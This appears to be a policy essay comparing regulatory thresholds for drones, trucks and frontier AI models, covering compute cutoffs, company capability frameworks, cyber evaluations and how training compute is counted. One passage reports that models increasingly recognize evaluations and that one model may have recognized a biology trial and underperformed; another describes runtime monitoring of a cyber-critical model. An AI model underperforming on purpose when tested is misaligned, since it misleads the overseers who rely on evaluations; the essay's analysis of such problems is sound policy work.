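Stockwell and Schulman did not state the areas in the last two rows, so those figures are inferred from their answers. Their threshold is nine times the task force's because their corrections to drag, area, energy transfer and tolerated energy each multiply the mass by between 1.6 and 1.8. The case for assuming more drag is strong. The larger area is partly a choice, because it describes a bigger drone than the task force had in mind.

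### Where the lethality figure came from

In the part of DJI's paper that drew attention, Stockwell and Schulman traced the curve linking energy to the chance of death back through its citations. MITRE had taken it from a 2010 British defense ministry paper on debris from accidental explosions, which had taken it from a 2007 report by a US explosives safety board. That report had drawn on a 2000 safety standard for missile ranges. The data behind the standard came from a 1968 study for a computer program that estimated casualties in a nuclear war.

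The 1968 researchers had results from firing small steel balls and cubes at animals and from crushing the skulls of cadavers. Most of the projectiles weighed less than 10 grams, but they extrapolated to objects of up to 50 kilograms, such as chunks of concrete. Because a nuclear war would have destroyed the hospitals, they counted 10 percent of superficial wounds as fatal. They judged the extrapolation reasonable partly because it roughly agreed with an old rule of thumb that 80 joules is the dangerous level, so the task force was partly relying on that rule when it used their curve to justify 80 joules.

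Stockwell and Schulman offered newer evidence from police "less-lethal" rounds, such as beanbags fired from shotguns. These carry roughly 160 to 250 joules, and on the old curve they would kill 80 to 95 percent of the people they hit. A 2004 US Justice Department report listed 782 injuries and 8 deaths, or about 1 percent. This is good evidence that the curve is too steep for blunt objects, but weaker evidence for a 200-joule limit on drones. The police figures cover hits anywhere on the body, while the task force's 30 percent is for a blow to the head, where a falling object is likely to land.

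The paper's other comparison is weaker. In the Second World War, .30-caliber rifle bullets carrying at least 2,000 joules killed just over 30 percent of those they hit, and from this the paper derives a registration line above 6 kilograms. With the task force's values for drag and area, 2,000 joules gives only 1.2 kilograms. The paper gets the higher figure by assuming a much larger drone. A bullet that passes through an arm also keeps much of its energy, and the paper raises the same objection about drones that rotate on impact. Researchers have since dropped and flown real drones into test dummies, and those results are a better guide than either analogy.

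Even a perfect lethality curve would explain only a small part of the variation in drone risk. Stockwell and Schulman gave each input in the task force's risk formula an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The results ranged from 10^-13 deaths per flight hour, for a skilled pilot over an empty park, to 10^-2, for a novice with a larger drone over a busy beach. The chance that a hit kills accounts for two of those eleven orders of magnitude, and population density accounts for four. Stockwell and Schulman concluded that this kind of calculation can't identify a lowest-risk drone. Their argument weakens the case for a 2.2-kilogram threshold as much as for a 250-gram one, and it supports rules that also consider where people fly.

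### How a registration number spread

The task force agreed to 250 grams as part of a compromise. Some members thought the threshold was so low that it would cover toys and discredit the registry, while others wanted no exemption at any weight. Several pointed out that other countries had adopted or were considering cutoffs of 1 or 2 kilograms. One group cited 25 years of FAA bird-strike records, in which birds averaging four pounds very rarely caused fatal accidents. The low threshold was tolerable because registering would be easy. The task force wanted registration to be online and free, with one registration number covering every drone a person owned. Members suggested a fee of a tenth of a cent if the law required one, but the FAA charged $5.

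The members said they had agreed on the weight "for registration purposes only" and that the FAA should not base operating restrictions on it "unless safety concerns require the FAA to take appropriate action." Stockwell and Schulman quote that sentence but stop before the exception, which makes the promise look firmer than it was.

As they had predicted, the figure spread to other rules. By the end of 2016 it had appeared in a draft European regulation and, according to press reports, in Russian rules and Canadian plans. European rules now use 250 grams and 80 joules to help decide how close to people a drone may fly. Regulators thus used the number to impose heavier duties than the light one its makers had accepted it for, and manufacturers began building drones that weighed 249 grams.

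### 10^26: above every public model

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, cataloged in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which AI developers would have to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In an online forum post, *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?*, academia_hack quoted this clause and asked what the rationale was.

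The line for biology is a thousand times lower, which suggests that the drafters had a particular danger in mind, but the order contains no calculation for either figure. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, reports that the drafters wanted an admittedly imperfect way to separate the best systems of the day from a more powerful next generation. No publicly available model had then reached the line. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed California's vetoed 2024 bill, called the operation count "sort of the best thing we have."

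State Senator Scott Wiener, that bill's sponsor, gave the fullest public defense of the number in a letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, had asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of size 10^26. Wiener replied that the threshold excluded models that "based on current evidence, lack the ability to cause critical harm." Developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous abilities, and all of those models fell below the threshold.

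A regulator could check this argument, but it justifies any threshold at or slightly above the largest model tested, and it gives no reason to prefer 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. A round power of ten is easy to remember, which probably helped. By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, state bills were already using the number.

### 10^25: just below the frontier

The EU's threshold changed tenfold during the last days of negotiation. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023 under pressure from their own AI companies, and preferred a code of conduct. The European Commission then proposed a weaker compromise that kept a stricter tier for the most powerful models.

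The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated November 28, contains a version of that compromise. A trilogue is a negotiation between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American order four weeks earlier. A model could also fall into the stricter tier by having 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

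Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the draft of December 6, changed the figure to 10^25, dropped the automatic presumption based on business users, and specified that the count was cumulative. Neither draft includes a reason for its number or for the change. Negotiators reached a deal on the whole act late on December 8, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe.

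One plausible explanation is that 10^26 would have covered no model on the market, and negotiators who wanted a stricter tier wanted it to apply to someone. The Commission's account is consistent with this. At a press briefing after the deal, reported in TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, officials said the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models, but that the legislators had not discussed whether the line would cover particular models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. It is hard to see how anyone could target frontier models without asking which models those were. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, written after the same briefing, called it "completely unclear" whom the strictest rules were for.

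On December 9 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 operations. He thought the threshold was too high. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, which the rules would cover, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the threshold would require the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned for. He estimated that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, about the price of 10^26 operations, but that many had spent more than the roughly $10 million that 10^25 cost, probably including the French firm Mistral.

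According to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the threshold exists "to capture the most advanced models," and the Commission may change it so that it continues to do so. A threshold with that purpose should rise as the largest models grow. Wiener instead wanted to exclude models too weak to cause great harm, which calls for a threshold that falls over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If legislators don't record why they chose a number, their successors can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

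### A procedure for setting the number

The task force had most of the right pieces but used them in an awkward order. It fixed an energy, found a mass, and only then asked whether the risk was tolerable. Someone setting a threshold could work the other way around:

1. State the harm and who suffers it. A drone that kills a pedestrian and a drone that disables a jet engine call for separate calculations, and perhaps separate lines.
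2. Write the causal model as a formula that runs from the regulated quantity to the harm, and trace each input back to the original measurement.
3. Fix the tolerated risk before calculating anything.
4. Solve for the number.
5. Publish the sensitivity, meaning how far the number moves when each doubtful input changes, together with the duty the number is meant to trigger.

For drones, step 3 turns out to matter enormously. Stockwell and Schulman cite a limit of 10^-6 deaths per flight hour that US test ranges apply to unmanned aircraft, and a stricter figure of 10^-8 that some analyses use for bystanders. Take the task force's inputs, but use the corrected target area of 0.1 square meters. The highest tolerable chance that a hit kills is then:

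tolerated risk × 100 ÷ (0.1 × 0.0039 × 0.2)

At a tolerance of 10^-8, the highest acceptable chance that the drone kills a person it hits is 1.3 percent. The task force's drone, at 30 percent, is 23 times the limit. At 10^-6 the limit is 128 percent, so a drone of this size would pass even if it killed everyone it hit. Both tolerances are respectable, but they lead to opposite rules, and a better drag coefficient would not settle which is right. Choosing between them is a political decision that the public should be able to see.

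Nobody can yet write a full formula for step 2 for AI models, but an official can still publish the reasoning behind a threshold, so that even readers who reject the rule can see how the number was chosen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has done this for its proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit allows for the strong abilities of existing models and for better algorithms arriving before the treaty took effect. MIRI wrote the explanation partly for negotiators who might later change the number.

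Wiener's argument can be put in the same form. Let C be the training compute of the largest model that has passed tests for dangerous abilities. A later model with fewer operations may be just as capable, so a line that has to remain safe for some years must sit below C:

line = C ÷ (gain from better algorithms × gain from improvements after training)

Suppose C is 4 × 10^25 and better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as estimated in the previous section. If the legislature revises the threshold every year, it can start at about 1.6 × 10^25. If the threshold has to last three years, it must start at 2.5 × 10^24. If it must also allow for a fivefold gain from improvements after training, the bottom of Heim and Koessler's range, it must start at 5 × 10^23.

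These inputs are rough, and the 4 × 10^25 is only an illustration, but a legislature can still use the formula to check its number. By this reasoning, to justify a 10^26 threshold for three years, it would need test results showing that a model trained with 1.6 × 10^27 operations was harmless, before allowing for improvements after training.

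## Setting a threshold on what a system can do

A capability threshold relates more directly to the harm than a weight or compute threshold does, but someone has to decide which ability matters, what evidence would reveal it and how much certainty to require. For frontier AI, the developers have made most of these decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

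### From a feared ability to a required safeguard

A developer starts by describing a way its model could contribute to a disaster, then names the ability that would make it possible. The dangers that appear most often in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for the dangers it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

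Other companies define the same danger differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires that the model's help add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Magic, a developer of coding models, set a numerical threshold. Its model crosses it if, among other things, the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected these definitions in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They concluded that most lack a specific threat model, and they want numerical thresholds so that a developer can see when a model is approaching one.

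The developer then chooses tests. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) screened the available cyber tests on three criteria: whether the best models still have room to improve, whether other groups have confirmed the results, and whether the test resembles the real danger. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, failed because models already solve about 93 percent of it. They preferred a simulated corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps from a fixed point of entry. The best models completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025 and 22 in April 2026, when some runs completed all 32 for the first time.

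Next, the developer decides what result counts as crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses it when it can finish the whole simulated attack using at most 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. The rule has to include this limit because models get further when they can use more tokens.

One proposed rule tries to keep a single lucky run from deciding the matter by requiring the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. This does not work, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, whether in ten runs or a thousand. To guard against luck, a regulator has to require the lower end to exceed some positive rate. If that rate is 5 percent, three successes in ten runs are enough, since the lower end of the usual 95 percent interval is then 6.7 percent, but two are not, since it is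 then 2.5 percent.

Ten runs are also too few to show that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten, and a tester would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Few company thresholds contain a number like this. OpenAI weighs test results and expert assessments against its written description of the threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a strong argument, for instance that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not fix the tests in advance, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to know which will be informative. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

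Developers add a margin because the tests are imperfect. An April 2026 update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025) announced "tracked capability levels," which, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, start a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof, treating GPT-5 as High in biology in 2025 without definitive evidence that the model belonged there. The EU's presumption about models above 10^25 operations works similarly, except that compute triggers it.

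Finally, the developer attaches safeguards to the threshold. OpenAI requires them before release for a High model and during development for a Critical model, even one it never plans to release. In its update, Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

Anthropic has loosened this last step. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the industry standard regardless of its competitors. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better on balance than commitments a company won't keep. But a threshold with a conditional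 safeguard gives the public less protection than the old wording promised.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | In version 3.0: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
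| What decides a crossing | An overall argument, with no tests fixed in advance | Tests and expert judgment against a written description | Early-warning tests and an overall assessment |
| Early line | None fixed | High, below Critical | Tracked levels, below critical levels |

These thresholds apply regardless of a model's size. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal compute thresholds, unlike its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act.

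### Astra: acting on "cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Earlier models, up to GPT-5.6-Sol, had rated High. OpenAI was still testing Astra and had not shown that the model could do what the Critical definition describes.

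OpenAI tightened its controls anyway. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

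On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had confirmed Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that result before strengthening its controls, it would have worked with the model for another 25 days under the weaker ones.

The case is good evidence for the margin but weaker evidence that the threshold slows development. In August OpenAI also paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face contributed to that decision. The controls that a Critical model requires were also not ready when the model arrived. Eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not moved to secure systems.

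Critical, the level Astra reached, is also the highest in the framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so a developer in this position has to define a new one.

### Putting company thresholds on one scale

In April 2026, two developers brought out models that could finish the simulated network attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had removed that category from its policy in February. A company can still take precautions that its policy doesn't require, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment it hasn't made.

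Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, which companies could exceed. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they translate each threshold into expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They add up the extra harm that a model causes across different kinds of attack. Their figures for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies show how the calculation works:

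- Without AI: 50,000 attempts × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion.
- Extra attempts made with AI: 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 0.6 is Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network. If anyone can use a model of that ability through a public interface, it adds $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion across ten kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues compare this increase with $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To bring the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them.

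| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The inputs are the researchers' own estimates, which they offer as illustrations, and the results depend heavily on them. They also estimated the success rate of the large-company attack by multiplying the chances of its separate steps, and got 0.084 instead of 0.6, which lowers the $12 billion in the example to $1.7 billion. The $1 billion benchmark is also a poor match, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small frauds spread over a year.

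A more serious problem is that the total barely depends on the test result. For a model that never finishes the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion, about 50 times the benchmark. Expected harm therefore cannot justify drawing the line between no completions and some. Anterola and colleagues accept this and justify their minimum by the transition itself, since no model before 2026 had finished the attack. The calculation is more useful for showing that the same model can be far over the benchmark or under it depending on who can use it, which a threshold on the model alone leaves out.

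The researchers could not derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Their formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, from planning to delivery. If a would-be attacker already succeeds at planning 80 percent of the time, help with planning can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.25. If the attacker succeeds at stabilizing the agent only 2 percent of the time, help at that stage could multiply it by up to 50. A threshold should therefore depend on the hard laboratory stages, but existing tests mostly measure knowledge. There are also almost no modern attacks to check an estimate against.

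Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 set in advance as a signal. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so Opus 4.5 falling short by 0.03 means very little.

### Triggering duties on a composite index

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The index stays useful when models reach the top score on some benchmarks, because Epoch AI can add harder ones.

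The proposal for a common rule starts from two company thresholds that look very different but require about the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's requires progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which yields 24 months' worth of progress, or 12 extra. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, that yields 15 months' worth, also 12 extra. The proposed rule is therefore a pace at least five times the trend over at least three months.

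They tried it on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's calculations put the model at 161, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company had released 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points per year

The earlier trend was 16.4 points per year, so the pace was 2.66 times that trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

A developer could progress at four times the trend for a whole year without triggering the rule, even though it would gain 36 extra months, three times what either company's threshold requires. A rule that counted accumulated progress ahead of the trend would catch this case. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, short of the required 12.

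In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would use the index to adjust duties continuously. Under one option, a developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. Government testers would track the index, which would ideally include some secret benchmarks, and raise or lower these minimums. Duties would not jump at a single threshold, but a developer could not plan its computing budget far ahead.

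They regard the index as a stand-in for risk and would prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A developer who stayed just under that limit for a year would impose a risk of about 11 percent, so the example is far from strict. The limit also depends on subjective estimates, which they concede makes the regime more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

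An index measures general ability, so a model's score might hardly rise if the model suddenly improved at one dangerous skill. An index therefore suits duties about the overall pace of AI better than duties about a particular weapon.

### Performance tests for drones and cars

The FAA's rules for flying small drones over people, in force since 2021, include an injury threshold. A Category 2 drone must cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy on impact. For Category 3 the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and the pilot may not fly over open-air gatherings. In both categories, the drone may have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Category 1 uses a weight threshold instead. A drone of 0.55 pounds or less with no such exposed parts needs no impact test. Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate.

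A maker can meet an injury limit by changing a drone's design instead of its weight. By Stockwell and Schulman's figures, a rigid, blunt drone with an area of 0.03 square meters, falling from a great height, could weigh about 240 grams and stay within 11 foot-pounds. If it crumpled or rotated so that only a third of its energy reached the person, it could weigh about 410 grams. A weight limit does not account for this difference. But an injury limit covers only what happens if the drone hits someone, so reliable and unreliable drones face the same test.

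SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, based on how the car and the person divide the driving rather than on how capable the car is. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person must take over when it asks. A Level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

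A system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do and who must respond when it fails. The level doesn't depend on how well the system drives, so a Level 4 system can drive badly. Regulators who attach duties to the levels are relying on the function the manufacturer declares. A company knows that function before it builds anything, but it can also choose it, and some carmakers have reason to stay at Level 2.

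Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a declared function with a performance test. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to let it travel autonomously, meaning that equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it to intervene immediately. The vehicle must also be able to do this safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It then decides whether to authorize the vehicle. If it does, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for offenses arising from how the car drives itself.

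The Act sets no numerical pass mark, and one would be hard to test on the road. Britain has roughly 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If a company used only fatal crashes as evidence, it would have to drive about 600 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving system does better. It therefore has to rely on simulations, less serious crashes and arguments about design, much as an AI developer relies on indirect evidence. British officials can at least compare a self-driving system with a human driver, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model that can find software flaws.

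### How capability tests fail

Capability tests become less useful as models improve. AI developers once relied on written questions about biological threats, but the best models now score near the top on them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, the best models score about 52 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. The test can still measure further improvement, but developers can no longer use it as an early warning of expert-level performance, because the best models are already past that level.

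When tests can no longer settle whether a system has crossed a threshold, the answer depends on how the threshold is worded. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to teams working on novel chemical and biological weapons, and that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. By July, its policy had set the threshold at the ability to substitute for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording is clearer and probably describes the danger more accurately. It is also a higher bar, and Anthropic set it for itself after its models had arguably cleared the old one, whereas a drone maker cannot change the 11 foot-pound limit.

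An AI model may also behave differently when tested, unlike a drone, which falls on a test dummy exactly as it falls on a pedestrian. Recent models increasingly recognize evaluations. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials, and Anterola and colleagues point out that it may have recognized the trial and underperformed, or that the difference may be noise. A high score still proves that a model has the ability, so this problem mostly undermines results that clear a model.

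Test results arrive late because a company needs at least a partly trained model to test for a dangerous ability, and someone could already steal that model or it could already act badly. A threshold based on the pace of progress is later still, because the jump it detects happened before the new model could help with research. Earlier thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's tracked levels, help with this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document why a run is safe before continuing any frontier training by trial and error.

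The developer usually runs the capability test. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on OpenAI's internal version of CyberGym, a test built on real software flaws, while the best published result on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20 percent. The two figures come from different setups and task sets, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model.

Drone makers also test their own products, but the FAA must first accept the test method, and makers must let the agency inspect their facilities and witness tests. California's AI law has no equivalent requirements. It penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, whatever tests the framework contains.

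OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will work on OpenAI's premises under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI will still decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

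## Counting mass, rated weight and training compute

A threshold on a measured quantity avoids disputes about which tests to trust, but it is clear only if the rules specify what to count, when to measure it, and whose figure decides. Drone and truck rules settle most of this in a few sentences. The rules for AI models leave so much open that the same model can fall above or below 10^26 operations, depending on who calculates the total.

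### What goes on the scale

The American registration rule uses a drone's weight at takeoff, including everything on board or attached, such as the battery, the memory card and a clip-on light. The European drone classes use the maximum take-off mass that the manufacturer declares. An owner can therefore push a drone over the American threshold by adding equipment, whereas its European class depends on the product as sold.

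The American and European limits also differ by half a gram. The American limit is 0.55 pounds, or 249.5 grams, and the European limit is 250 grams, so a drone of 249.8 grams exceeds only the American limit. The difference matters because manufacturers aim close to the limit and drones from the same factory vary in weight. Suppose a factory's drones average 249 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram. About 16 percent of them weigh more than 250 grams, and about 32 percent weigh more than 0.55 pounds. To keep all but one in a thousand under 250 grams, the factory would have to aim for an average of 246.9 grams.

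The FAA doesn't weigh hobby drones before they go on sale, and its registration rule has no allowance for factory variation. An owner whose "249-gram" drone really weighs 251 grams has to register it. In Europe, responsibility for an overweight drone falls largely on the maker, who signs a declaration that the product meets the requirements of its class. National authorities can order products that don't meet those requirements off the market.

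Counting everything attached to a drone can discourage safety equipment. Exposed propeller blades can keep a drone out of the FAA's Category 1 for flight over people, but adding guards to a 249-gram drone pushes it over that category's weight limit. The ultralight rule excludes parachutes and similar emergency devices from its 254-pound limit, so a pilot can add one without needing a certified aircraft. Drone regulators could copy that exclusion, though guards would still add to the weight that hits a person in a collision.

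### A truck's rating and a truck's weight

The manufacturer prints a truck's gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR) on a label, usually by the driver's door, and the rating stays the same whether the truck is full or empty. A truck rated at 33,000 pounds still requires a commercial license when it is empty and weighs 13,000 pounds. In a collision with an 1,800-kilogram car, the empty truck would change the car's speed by 77 percent of the closing speed, compared with 89 percent at its full rated weight.

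A manufacturer sets its truck's weight rating, but federal rules require the rating to be at least the truck's unloaded weight, plus its rated cargo, plus 150 pounds for each seat. The manufacturer also chooses the cargo rating, so it can sell much the same truck under different weight ratings.

For this reason, the federal rules apply the 10,001-pound and 26,001-pound thresholds to the rating or the actual weight, whichever is greater. A driver without a commercial license can drive a truck rated at 26,000 pounds, but not if it is loaded to 27,000. Trailers count as well. A pickup rated at 9,900 pounds is below the federal carrier threshold on its own, but if it tows a trailer rated at 7,000 pounds on an interstate job, the combination is well above it.

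A truck's manufacturer declares its rated weight, so a driver knows which license the job requires before anyone loads the truck. A weighbridge can then show whether the truck exceeds its rating. AI developers also declare their own training compute, but outsiders have no equivalent way to check the figure. Even with the finished model, they can only estimate how many operations were used to train it.

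### Two ways to estimate operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate training compute by any method that is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent, and they describe two methods.

A developer can multiply the operations needed for each piece of training data by the amount of data. When a language model of the usual design makes a prediction about one token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

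C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those models P should be the number used per token.

The developer can instead start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilization, the share of that peak the chips reached.

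For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the token formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the model was trained for 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds) on 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization, the chip formula gives 25,000 × (7.2 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, which is also 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

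The match depends on the 40 percent figure. At 56 percent, the same chips and hours would give 10^26. Chip-monitoring software usually reports the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100 percent even when the chip is doing far less arithmetic than it could. A company that used a 95 percent reading from that software would get 1.7 × 10^26.

The chip formula also counts work that the token formula leaves out. If engineers abandon a failed run and start again, the chip-hours include the failed run but the final token count does not. Developers often repeat some calculations to save memory, and these repeats also add to the chip-hours, but the Commission excludes them. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Because a chip like the H100 has a peak speed about twice as high on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, the developer has to use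 the peak speed for the format it trained in.

### The same model above and below 10^26

The 7.2 × 10^25 covers only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text. Suppose the company also did the following:

- It trained the model by reinforcement learning on 4 trillion tokens. The model wrote these tokens (two operations per parameter) and then learned from them (six).
- It had an earlier model of the same size write 25 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. It kept the best 5 trillion, which are among the 30 trillion above, and discarded the rest.
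- It abandoned a first attempt at pre-training after 5 trillion tokens.
- It trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The table sets these against the Commission's list and against the definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Work | Operations | Commission counts it | SB 53 names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
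| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text it kept | 0.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Writing the synthetic text it discarded | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Abandoned first attempt | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Training the reward model (assumed) | 0.3 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Training the earlier model, on 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

Counting only the main run, as Heim and Koessler advise, gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Adding the steps that SB 53 names brings the total to 8.5 × 10^25, still below California's threshold. The Commission's method gives 10.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Counting all the compute the company used gives 16.8 × 10^25.

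The result depends on whether the discarded synthetic text is counted. Without it, even the Commission's total would be 8.9 × 10^25. The Commission includes it because the company had to generate all the samples to pick the good ones. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

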